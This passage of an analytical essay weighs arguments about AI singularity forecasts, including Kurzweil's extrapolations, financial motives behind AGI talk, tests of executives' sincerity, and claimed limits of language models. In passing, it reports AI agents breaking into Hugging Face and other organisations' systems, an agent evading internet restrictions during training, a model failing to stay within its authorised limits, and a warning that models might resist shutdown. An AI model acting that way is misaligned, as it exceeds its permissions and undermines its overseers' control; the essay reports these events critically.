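This is the S-curve objection, which the forecaster Theodore Modis has raised against Kurzweil. Growth towards a ceiling looks exponential at first. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts at 1 with nearly the same growth rate but has a ceiling of 1,000. After five years they stand at 32 and 31, a gap too small to detect in noisy data. After ten years they stand at 1,024 and 506, and after fifteen at 32,768 and 970. Someone who has seen only the first five years cannot tell which curve the data follow, so they have no grounds for predicting either continued exponential growth or a nearby ceiling.

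Kurzweil answers that a new technology takes over when the old one levels off, and this answer is stronger than critics tend to acknowledge. By his figures, a dollar bought over twenty times as much computation in 2023 as it would have if computation per dollar had only kept pace since 2005 with the growth in transistor counts described by Moore's law. So computation kept getting cheaper while chipmakers argued about whether Moore's law was dead.

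Still, his answer is itself an extrapolation from only four transitions between five kinds of hardware. Other technologies ran out of successors. Airliners became much faster when jets replaced propellers, but today's fly at about the same speed as those of the 1960s. Engineers built a supersonic replacement, Concorde, but it was too expensive for most airlines.

More computing power is also not the same as more intelligence, because a faster computer running a bad program still produces bad answers. The consultant Olivier Ezratty pointed out on his blog in 2016 that much digital progress comes from algorithms and software, for which nobody was measuring an equivalent of Moore's law. But Ganascia's own history of AI shows that its progress also depended on computing power. In the Courier, he attributes the field's revival since 2010 to machines powerful enough to apply deep learning to enormous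 quantities of data.

The objections about Moore's law count against Kurzweil's dates but much less against the forecasts made in 2026, because neither Lifland and colleagues nor Chan and colleagues get their dates by extending a line of transistor counts. Computing power matters to both, but a company can get more of it by buying more chips, even if the chips do not become denser. The worry about induction also applies to the newer forecasts, because their curves cover only a few years and so show even less than Kurzweil's about where a ceiling might be.

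### A chart that always ends today

Kurzweil also claims that acceleration is much older than computers. He collects milestones from the history of life and technology and finds that they come faster and faster. It took five thousand years to get from the horse-drawn cart to the car, but less than a century to get from the car to the Moon. The science writer Adam Becker, who has a doctorate in astrophysics, disputes this argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). He concludes that Kurzweil's best-known chart of these milestones shows a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale, not an exponential trend.

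The chart plots how long ago each milestone occurred against how long the next one took to arrive, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fall close to a straight line, but this is less impressive than it looks. If someone chose milestones from 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the gaps between them would be 900,000, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Each gap would be nine-tenths of the time from the earlier milestone to the present, so the points would lie on a perfectly straight line, whatever events were chosen.

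People tend to choose milestones in roughly this way because they know more about recent history and consider more of it important. A scholar in the year 1000 with the same habit could have drawn the same line, ending in that year. If progress were exponential, the gaps between milestones would halve at regular intervals, and the points would form a curve on these axes. Taken literally, the straight line means that milestones become infinitely frequent at the moment somebody draws the chart.

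Kurzweil found the same pattern in lists from fifteen different sources. Using other people's lists addresses the worry that he picked convenient events himself, but all fifteen authors live in the present and share the same bias. Progress may still have accelerated, and the last two centuries surely changed daily life more than the two before them. This objection undermines only the claim that computing follows a law as old as life. It doesn't affect the graph of computing prices, which has ordinary calendar dates along the bottom.

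### What does a resemblance to religion prove?

Ganascia told La Réserve Magazine that he saw nothing to fear in the "ancestral myth of the creature turning against the creator". The neuroscientist Yehezkel Ben-Ari, who read Ganascia's book, writes in *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution reviewed by the preachers* (2017) that Ganascia likens the singularity to the monotheistic religions and their belief in a better world. The blurb of Ganascia's *Le mythe de la singularité* calls the idea a new millenarianism, a belief that a total transformation of the world is near.

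Becker draws the comparison from Kurzweil's life. Kurzweil's father died of a heart attack in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. Kurzweil has kept fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and bills, and he expects a future AI to combine them with DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew him. He claims the result would be a re-creation of his father that he could talk to. The science journalist John Horgan more bluntly calls the movement a cult in Horgan (2025), *The Singularity Cult*. When he debated Kurzweil at a conference in 2008, he considered the movement a harmless joke and pointed out how little progress science had made against cancer and schizophrenia. He now takes it seriously, because ChatGPT surprised him and because some of the richest people in the world have adopted a version of the idea and have influence in Washington.

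Proponents noticed the likeness long ago. Becker recounts that Vinge, in the afterword to his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious excitement about the year 2000 should coincide with what he saw as objective evidence of an approaching singularity.

An idea's resemblance to religion is a reason to discount people's enthusiasm for it. Kurzweil's grief makes his confidence about resurrection weaker evidence, though it does not make his forecast wrong. This reasoning applies to the singularity's religious promises, such as immortality and the return of the dead. It barely applies to a prediction that AI will automate AI research, which does not promise salvation. It also fits badly with Coxon, who expects disaster and gave up his job.

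The singularity's resemblance to religious myth doesn't refute it, though some people treat it as if it did. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, called his rivals' fascination with AGI "very religious" and added, "I'm a strong atheist. So I don't believe in AGI", according to Hogg (2024), *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs' obsession with AI*. But atheism is a view about gods and has no bearing on what engineers can build. Human flight also appeared in myth, in the Greek story of Icarus, long before anyone built an aeroplane.

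The comparison is more useful when it looks at how believers treat evidence. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven argued in *MIT Technology Review* that belief in AGI looks like a conspiracy theory. *Intelligence artificielle générale* (Guillaud, 2025) summarises what he thinks such a theory needs: a scheme flexible enough to keep people believing when events go against it, a better future open only to those who uncover hidden truths, and a hope of rescue from the horrors of this world. Outsiders can check for flexibility, and Good's predictions give some support to the charge. According to Becker, Good predicted in 1962 that a computer able to design a better computer would probably exist by 1978, but three years later he extended the date to the end of the century. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, has moved its dates both later and earlier. If 2027 and 2028 pass without a Superhuman AI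 Researcher, its members' response will be a much better test of whether this is a faith than any likeness between their scenario and the Book of Revelation.

Ganascia's more recent book, *Mythologies de l'IA*, uses "myth" in another sense. According to Fabula's *Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, Mythologies de l'IA. Ulysse et les périls du numérique*, he follows the critic Roland Barthes in examining the modern mythologies around AI, and compares its dangers with those Odysseus meets on his way home. In his comparison, for example, AI holds us captive as Calypso held Odysseus, and hypnotises us like the Sirens. Barthes's own *Mythologies* included essays on real things, such as wine, wrestling and the Citroën DS. A myth in this sense is a set of meanings that a culture attaches to something, so superintelligence could be a myth and still arrive when predicted.

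### Firefighters who light the fire

Ganascia's most quoted image is the *pompier pyromane*, the firefighter who starts fires. Leroux and Larivée credit his book with the idea and apply it to technology leaders who warn about AI while investing enormous sums in it. Their own hypothesis about motive is that by predicting a bad outcome, these leaders can still appear respectable if one occurs.

Ganascia names power as the companies' motive. In an interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin, he said his book had warned that the digital giants want to take over the central functions of the state, including internal security, finance, justice and defence. He did not describe a conspiracy, and pointed out that the companies are all rivals. The image could easily be read as an accusation that companies promote the singularity to raise money, but there is no known first-hand statement by Ganascia saying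 so.

A wish to replace the state does not by itself explain why someone would predict superintelligence, but the philosopher Anne Alombert suggests a connection. In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, she describes the singularity as part of a mythology that serves Californian industry. She quotes a 1980 lecture by the philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who complained that advertisers had taken over scientists' metaphors, such as the "artificial brain". He thought this hid decision-makers behind the anonymity of the machine. If the public believes that AI develops by itself, it may not ask who chose to build it or who profits. This is plausible, and it would be true whether or not superintelligence is coming.

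Proponents of the singularity can share this political worry. The French doctor and essayist Laurent Alexandre is one such proponent, and Ganascia praised his "excellent intuitions" about the power of these companies in the same interview. In the interview *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, Alexandre predicts that AI will surpass the intelligence of nearly all humans in 2027. He too wants people to keep control of decisions and to forbid AI from improving itself unchecked.

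The firefighter image explains the motives of only some people who warn about AI. It fits Musk, who warns about AI and sells it, but not Hawking, a physicist with no AI company, whom Ganascia lists beside Musk in the Courier. A company head who sincerely believed that somebody was going to build superintelligence might well build it first and warn everyone at the same time, so we can't tell from the behaviour alone who is cynical and who is sincere. Mensch also has an interest, since he competes with the companies whose beliefs he mocks.

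## Does talk of superintelligence raise money, and would that make it false?

Talk of superintelligence probably helps some companies raise money, though it is hard to say how much, because most of them also sell products that customers want. Their leaders have a reason to make superintelligence sound close, so their claims are weaker evidence, but a forecast can be true even if everyone who repeats it is trying to raise money.

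### How a promise or a warning could pay

*How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025) quotes the technology-policy scholar Milton Mueller, who sees a business incentive for companies to promote AGI because each can claim that it will get there first. Nobody has agreed on what counts as AGI, so a company can keep making the claim for as long as investors believe it. A senior executive at an AI company told MIT Technology Review that AGI always has to be six months to a year away. If it were any further off, the executive said, the companies couldn't recruit people from the trading firm Jane Street, and if it were almost here, there would be no point.

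Tobacco companies spent decades denying that cigarettes caused cancer, so it is less obvious why an AI company would advertise that its product might kill everyone. James O'Sullivan's essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, argues that leaders who warn of extinction present themselves as the guardians humanity needs. Talk of a distant catastrophe also draws attention away from present harms they might have to answer for, such as software that times warehouse workers' every movement. O'Sullivan thinks even the usual dates are convenient, because AGI that is five to twenty years away is near enough to justify investing at once and far enough away to put off accountability.

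Michael I. Jordan, the machine-learning pioneer, suggested another motive, related to the stock market, when Cerf interviewed him for the French newspaper Libération in October 2026. Listed companies have to explain missed targets to shareholders every three months, and Jordan thinks AI companies want to be able to say they missed theirs because they were saving humanity. He called this "a ready-made excuse". Cerf asked whether "fear marketing" explained the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face that summer. Jordan replied that it was part of the explanation, but he mainly blamed bad engineering.

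Arthur Mensch of Mistral has a different explanation. "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God," he said in April 2024, in remarks reprinted in *Mistral boss says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI outsmarting humans* (Hogg, 2025). This is in tension with the accusation of salesmanship, because someone with a religious belief in AGI is sincere. Some leaders may be believers and others salespeople, and one person can be both, but a critic needs to say which charge applies to whom.

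The convenient dates are also a problem for the critics, because if six months and twenty years are both convenient, convenience doesn't explain why anyone chooses one over the other. If the executive's remark is right, the promised date should move back a month for every month that passes, which outsiders can check. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher has not moved so far. In October 2025, Altman gave it as March 2028, about 29 months ahead, and in September 2026 it was still March 2028, about 18 months ahead.

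### What investors were promised

The clearest cases are start-ups whose stated aim is superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist, left in 2024 to co-found Safe Superintelligence. A company with that name would find it hard to raise money without talking about superintelligence. Press reports in May 2026 put the funding of another start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, at $650 million, but that figure is best treated as unconfirmed.

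Bigger companies raise money on both the promise of superintelligence and their ordinary business. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. Its investors were buying a share in ChatGPT as well as in any future AGI. But Altman has used claims about the distant future to justify current spending. According to MIT Technology Review, when he promoted a data-centre partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia worth up to $100 billion, he claimed on television that without such data centres people would have to choose between a cure for cancer and free education.

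The largest example is Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026, which raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Investors paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 the company had expected (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). The shares closed their first day just above $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

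Anthropic had warned these investors, in documents it filed in October, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It added that recursive self-improvement might produce new models too quickly for the company to evaluate them and make them safe. David Hsu, who studies entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that "capability could outpace safety".

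Anthropic's leaders would have signed much the same filing whether they were sincere or cynical, so it should not be treated as fear marketing. American companies must tell investors about serious risks, and shareholders can sue a company that leaves one out. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic's warning that its models might "resist shutdown" is unusual, but its models had already broken into other organisations' systems, so the company would have been foolish not to mention the risk of models misbehaving.

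The filing is better evidence of how badly Anthropic needs investors. The company had lost money every year since its founding in 2021, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It had also agreed to pay Musk's SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power, once all of it was available. The company was due to receive about $79.4 billion from the listing, by the figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That would cover this one contract for a little over two years. Leaders with bills like these have a strong motive to keep investors optimistic.

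But investors may not be paying for superintelligence in particular. Mistral raised $113 million a month after its launch, before it had a product, although its chief executive does not believe in AGI. O'Sullivan argues that belief in AGI explains Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, but he also notes that Microsoft built OpenAI's models into many of its commercial products, which would be reason enough to invest. After Anthropic's listing, the investor Gavin Ezekowitz told Moran that the market might be moving away from paying for computing power "at any cost" and towards judging companies by what they achieve with it.

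### When AGI had a price

For several years, a lot of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the terms from 2019, when OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology.

This required a definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is vague enough for two companies to dispute indefinitely. According to documents reported by The Information, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 that AGI would exist once OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, or about $100 billion. Because that definition measures profit, it would include a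 shopping assistant that earned enough and exclude a machine cleverer than any scientist if nobody would pay for its work. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* uses the figure to argue that definitions of AGI tend to suit the finances of the people trying to build it, and in this case the argument is convincing.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Their revenue-sharing arrangement would last until the panel verified AGI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI therefore had something to gain from declaring AGI, and Microsoft had a reason to want the claim checked.

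That incentive has apparently gone. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments to it would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft also keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology through 2032. Both Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst group, conclude that the AGI clause is no longer in force. So when Altman announced in July that we are now in the singularity, he was not trying to get out of paying Microsoft, though he may still have had investors in mind.

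The contracts show that the definition of AGI was open to negotiation, but they are poor evidence about when AGI will arrive. The two companies might have dropped the clause because they had decided AGI was decades away and the clause was unnecessary, or because they thought AGI was imminent and wanted to avoid an expensive dispute. Microsoft's stated reasons were simplicity and predictability.

### The idea is older than the money

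People were predicting superintelligence before anyone was raising money for it. Alan Turing said in a 1951 radio broadcast that we should expect machines "to take control" at some stage, and Good described his intelligence explosion in 1965. For a long time, the idea was bad for people's careers. Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", told MIT Technology Review that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put you "on the lunatic fringe". Researchers were still dismissive when he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. By then, Ben Goertzel, who used Legg's phrase as a book title, had already had a start-up go bust.

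Profit therefore can't explain where the idea came from, but it may help explain why it spread. In the 1955 funding application that gave the field of artificial intelligence its name, John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed to find out how machines could "improve themselves". Researchers have thus been seeking money on this promise since the field was named. O'Sullivan also describes how donors from the effective altruism movement, who try to do the most good by careful calculation, have paid for research on the risks of advanced AI. Their money helped make it possible to build a career on what had been a fringe concern.

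In some cases the belief came first and attracted the money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for twenty-five years, reportedly introduced the investor Peter Thiel to DeepMind's founders, and Thiel became one of its first big backers. Altman later credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI". The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. That may be true, but Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the work altogether, so the industry's growth is hardly evidence that he was trying to promote it.

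The motive argument also fits Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio poorly, because they issue their warnings from outside the companies. Jordan treats them differently from the executives. He credits Bengio with practical work on safety. He says Hinton believes that we understand the brain, can reproduce it in silicon, and can then make many copies and combine what they learn until the result is superintelligence. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. He may be right, but this is an objection to Hinton's reasoning, and its strength doesn't depend on whether Hinton has a financial stake in AI.

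### Testing sincerity with invented numbers

You can't tell from words alone whether a company's leaders believe what they say, but some of their actions might help. Suppose 100 companies have sincere leaders, 100 have cynical ones, and all 200 announce that superintelligence is near. Hearing the announcement doesn't help you distinguish the two groups, so the chance that a given company's leaders are sincere stays at 50%.

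Now suppose that 60 of the sincere companies and 20 of the cynical ones cancel a profitable product because they consider it unsafe. Sincere companies are then three times as likely to take this costly step. Of the 80 companies that cancelled a product, 60 are sincere, so the chance that any one of them is sincere rises to 75%. Of the other 120, only 40 are sincere, so the chance for each of those falls to 33%.

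The result depends on how much more likely sincere leaders are than cynical ones to act this way. If cynical leaders would make the same sacrifice for another reason, such as fear of a lawsuit, even an expensive act may be very weak evidence of sincerity. If 60 sincere companies and 40 cynical ones cancelled a product, the chance that any one of them was sincere would rise only to 60%.

### The pauses, the slowdown and a resignation

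OpenAI made two expensive decisions in September 2026. After an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, the company said it would pause other training runs in which its most capable models used tools, as Press Trust of India (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It then shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

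These acts count against the idea that the danger is made up for show, because OpenAI gave up time and probably sales while competing with Anthropic and Google. But they are weaker evidence of sincerity than those sacrifices suggest, because a cynical company might well have shelved the model too. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits and stricter laws. The tests also concerned what existing models do, and someone could sincerely worry about an agent that exceeds its permissions while still thinking superintelligence is a fantasy.

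Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down is harder to interpret. He argued that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Jordan dismissed such calls as "theater". He thinks the companies know that they will keep going, and that they want to control how governments regulate them. A company does give up little by calling for a general slowdown if its rivals refuse, and a slowdown might suit a company that is ahead.

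But the warnings also expose AI companies to legal risk. A coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. Lawyers who have to prove that a company knew about a danger can quote its chief executive. It is also not clear that Anthropic needed Jordan's ready-made excuse, since its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about thirteen times what it had been a year earlier.

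On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment" of AI and not to bend to "business or political pressure". Sincere and cynical leaders could both say this, but keeping the promise could be very expensive. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the shareholder votes, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever*, so outside shareholders can't outvote them if they decide to delay a model. Founders who only wanted power would like this arrangement too, but they can't easily blame shareholders if they break the promise. Jordan's theory will also become easier to test, because if Anthropic misses a target and blames safety, outsiders can ask which model it delayed and for how long.

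O'Sullivan's main evidence of cynicism comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and the directors who had opposed him were leaving. O'Sullivan concludes that the company's mission was never about saving humanity. The episode shows how much power an investor can have over a board, but it is weaker evidence about what the employees believed. Someone who sincerely wanted OpenAI to build safe AGI might have thought it had a better chance with Altman than with no staff.

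Jordan is particularly scathing about Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. He considers such resignations "a grand moralizing performance" by naive young people who know they will attract attention. He says they claim to be giving up money but already have their stock options. NDTV reported that month that Coxon had left before his equity vested. If that is right, he probably forfeited some of it, and two months later it would have been worth a great deal. He may still have acted partly for attention, but he seems more sincere than Jordan allows.

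### Sincere people can be wrong

Suppose a costly act persuades you that a company's leaders are 75% likely to be sincere, up from 50%. How much more you should trust their forecast depends on how often sincere and cynical forecasters are right. Say, again with invented numbers, that superintelligence arrives on time for 30% of sincere forecasters and 20% of cynical ones, who would have made the same forecast whatever the evidence. The forecast's chance of being right then rises only from 25% to 27.5%.

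The effort would be more worthwhile if sincere leaders had excellent judgement. If they were right 80% of the time and the cynics were still right 20% of the time, the same evidence would raise the forecast's chances from 50% to 65%. Sincerity matters only as far as sincere people know something the rest of us don't. Coxon, for example, may know a lot about how Anthropic trains its models, but nobody has experience of human extinction.

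By the same logic, executives' motive for predicting superintelligence doesn't make the prediction false. If they would predict it whether or not it was coming, their prediction isn't evidence either way. Someone who thought superintelligence by 2030 was 20% likely before hearing a sales pitch should still think it 20% likely afterwards. Concluding that the prediction is false because of who made it is the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its origin.

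A sales pitch should make you more doubtful in one situation, when a company could easily demonstrate an achievement and would gain from doing so, but only announces it. You can then reasonably suspect that the demonstration would fail. Musk's announcement that superintelligence had arrived deserves this suspicion, because he offered no specific evidence. The suspicion is less justified for forecasts about 2028, because nobody can yet demonstrate what they predict.

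O'Sullivan writes that the prophecy of AGI attracts money and researchers, so that the future "narrows to match the prediction". If he is right, the hype makes AGI more likely, and a critic who accepts his argument should take the forecast somewhat more seriously. Donovan (2025) suggests the opposite in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* A longtime supporter of fusion energy, he complains that hype in such fields diverts money from hard engineering problems to quick investments that often collapse. Both effects are plausible, and it is unclear which is larger.

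O'Sullivan thinks the fundamental question is who benefits from making us believe that AGI is coming, and he wants citizens to have more say over the technology whether or not AGI arrives. His political argument is respectable and doesn't depend on the forecast being false, so proponents of the singularity could accept it without changing their predicted dates.

### The critics have interests too

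Yann LeCun, who mocked Musk's announcement, chairs a company called Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026), an announcement by AMI investor Cathay Innovation, presents the company's "world models" as the foundation of systems that can understand the world and plan. AMI has a better pitch if today's language models are a dead end, as LeCun says they are. He may still be right, and his technical case needs an answer on its merits.

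Besides competing with OpenAI and Google, Mensch has a stake in how AI is regulated. As Hogg points out, he has called for light regulation in Europe, which might explain why he plays down the more alarming possibilities. Mensch also argued that letting American competitors set the rules was unsafe, and that Europe needed a champion such as Mistral. If AGI is a religious fantasy, there is less reason to regulate his company strictly and no reason to think his American rivals are about to leave it behind.

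Nvidia has backed both sides by investing in AMI and making a deal with OpenAI, and it sells chips to companies with differing views about AGI. Huang's lack of support for Amodei's proposal also suits Nvidia, because a slowdown could reduce demand for its chips. Jordan has no rival company to promote in the interview, but he has spent years arguing that people should treat AI as an economic and social phenomenon, and if superintelligence arrived, he would have been wrong about something important. That gives him a much weaker interest than a billion dollars would, though academics can be very attached to their views.

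It would be inconsistent to discount Altman's forecasts because he runs OpenAI but accept LeCun's because he is a famous scientist. If we discount both, the question is about as open as it was without their forecasts.

### Whose word needs checking?

The motive to raise money is a reason to demand more checking of a company's claims, especially figures that only its own staff can see, such as how much of its research AI now does. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight than those that serve it. Altman had little to gain by saying that OpenAI might completely fail to build an automated researcher by its target date, so that remark is more informative than the target.

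When people stand to profit from a claim, it is often better to discount their endorsement than the document they signed. Pachocki and Clark, who co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, work for companies that would profit if investors took an intelligence explosion seriously, so their signatures should persuade us less than Hinton's or Bengio's. But anyone who suspects wishful thinking can redo the paper's calculation from the historical data.

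## Are there limits that today's kind of AI cannot pass?

Today's kind of AI may have such limits, but nobody has demonstrated one. Critics have listed many things they said AI could never do with present methods, and in 2026 AI systems did some of the hardest of them, including much of the work of proving the Riemann hypothesis. The strongest remaining objections concern physical skill and reliability. Current systems do badly at both, but that doesn't show that later ones can't do them well.

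Most of these arguments are about large language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous quantities of text. Developers also train the leading systems of 2026 by rewarding correct answers, and let them run programs and check their own work. An argument against text prediction alone may therefore not apply to the systems that companies sell.

### What text leaves out

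Yann LeCun argues that an intelligent system needs a "world model", an internal model of how its surroundings will change if it acts, because choosing an action requires predicting its effects. Children build theirs by watching and touching things long before they can read. Text contains only a fraction of this knowledge, because writers leave out what every reader already knows. LeCun concludes that a system trained to predict text learns how people talk about the world but not how it works. He would instead train systems on video and other sensory data to predict the gist of what happens next. In September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy, and he chairs a company that is building his alternative.

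If LeCun is right, language models should fail on everyday physics that nobody bothers to write down. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explains this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Chatbots were answering this example correctly by 2023, so text evidently contains more everyday physics than he thought.

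But describing what a table does is much easier than carrying one downstairs. The stronger version of his claim is that such systems won't act skilfully in unfamiliar physical surroundings, or learn to do so as quickly as people. A correct answer in a chat window doesn't test this version.

### Guessing the explanation

The computer scientist Erik J. Larson based his argument in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) on a distinction between three kinds of inference. If you know that rain always wets the street and that it has rained, you can deduce that the street is wet. If you have seen rain wet the street a hundred times, you can infer by induction that the next rain will wet it too. If you find the street wet but the sky is clear and the next street is dry, you will suspect a burst pipe rather than rain. This inference to the best explanation is called abduction.

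Larson argues that people constantly rely on abduction, or inferring an explanation from evidence, in conversation as much as in science. He distinguishes it from deduction because the conclusion can be false even when all the evidence is true, and from induction because the right explanation may never have appeared in the data. Older AI programs performed deduction and machine learning performs induction, but nobody has a method for abduction. He therefore concludes that more data and faster chips will not produce general intelligence. He doesn't claim that general intelligence is impossible, only that it needs a discovery that nobody has made and whose timing nobody can predict.

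If his argument is right, today's systems will do badly at coming up with new hypotheses. Its weak step is inferring that no machine will have a method for this because nobody can write one down. Nobody could write down a good method for recognising a cat in a photograph either, but neural networks learned to do it from examples.

### The mind as a complex system

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reach the much stronger conclusion that no computer will ever have general intelligence. They argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the brain and body together. The parts of such a system keep changing how they affect one another, its behaviour depends on context, and its past behaviour is not a representative sample of its future behaviour. In their view, mathematicians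 can model a planet's orbit because its laws stay fixed, but they have no equations that would reproduce a system of this kind, and computers can only run mathematical models.

The main question is whether a machine has to reproduce the mind or only match what it achieves. Meteorologists can't predict the weather a month ahead, but their programs can generate realistic weather. Similarly, a machine can say something sensible without being able to predict what a particular person would say next. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a general intelligence has to cope with a world that is also complex, where past data are a poor guide. That is a fair reply, but it replaces a claim about what mathematics can model with a testable claim about how well machines handle new situations.

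Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will not master human language or social interaction. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a Turing test in which judges chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Landgrebe and Smith could reasonably reply that five minutes of small talk is not mastery, but they would then have to say how long a conversation would count. Their central premise, that no mathematics can capture a mind, is even harder to test, because its defenders can always say that a successful machine succeeded without having a mind.

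### Beyond the training data

Gary Marcus makes the most easily tested argument for such limits. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he described neural networks, in their usual form, as function approximators, which means they use examples to learn a rule for turning inputs into outputs. The rule works less well as inputs become less like the examples. Cases unlike the examples keep arising, so the system will make mistakes that are hard to foresee. More data will cover more of these cases, but not all of them.

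The 2024 essay *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* compared a language model to a times table that stops at 12 × 12 and is no help with 13 × 14. It acknowledged that models generalise a little better than that, but said that their unreliability could "never be solved", given how they work, and that AI would need to combine neural networks with older, rule-based programs.

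Marcus predicts that today's AI systems will solve small or familiar versions of a problem and fail on larger or less familiar ones. His favourite example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of discs between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Apple researchers found in 2025 that language models could solve it with a few discs but failed with more, although the same procedure works for any number.

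Marcus reports in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that a group at Tufts University found something similar in robots. With three blocks, the better of two neural robot-control models succeeded 34% of the time, while a hybrid with a rule-based planner succeeded 95% of the time. With four blocks, which none of the systems had seen, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and neither neural model finished the task. These results are good evidence about those two models, but much weaker evidence about the far larger systems that companies released later in 2026. They provide no evidence about whether training could fix the problem.

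Marcus's *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed* also cites a survey from Caltech and Stanford of the ways language models reason badly. A list of failures is useful to engineers, but it doesn't show how common they are or whether they are getting rarer.

Marcus's recent position is milder than the one he took in 2024. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published on 13 November, Marcus (2026) still complains of unreliability. But he concedes that things are arguably improving, and objects that they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars investors are spending. Someone could accept this objection about investment and still expect AGI.

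### Puzzles that nobody has practised

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles problems it hasn't practised. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, finds the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Many rules would fit the examples, and the solver has to pick the sensible one, so the puzzles test a small-scale version of Larson's abduction as well as Marcus's generalisation. OpenAI's model o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% in September 2026, according to OpenAI's own table.

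ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. Players must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can finish every game, and a perfect score means playing as efficiently as they do. The best AI system at launch scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September, as the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

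The foundation also published a score of 99.9% for Astra on the same day. The difference comes from the harness, the software that gives a model the state of the game and controls what it can remember. The foundation's standard harness is the same for every company's model. For the 99.9% run, the foundation used a different harness, with features that OpenAI had designed to manage what the model remembers during a long game. That score is therefore not comparable with the 0.50% or the 30.16%, and the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is not progress over time.

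A result obtained with a harness, the software built around a model, is still relevant to the question of limits. A good harness is one of today's methods, so the result helps show what those methods can do, provided that nobody has built the answers into the harness. Comparing models does require using the same harness for each.

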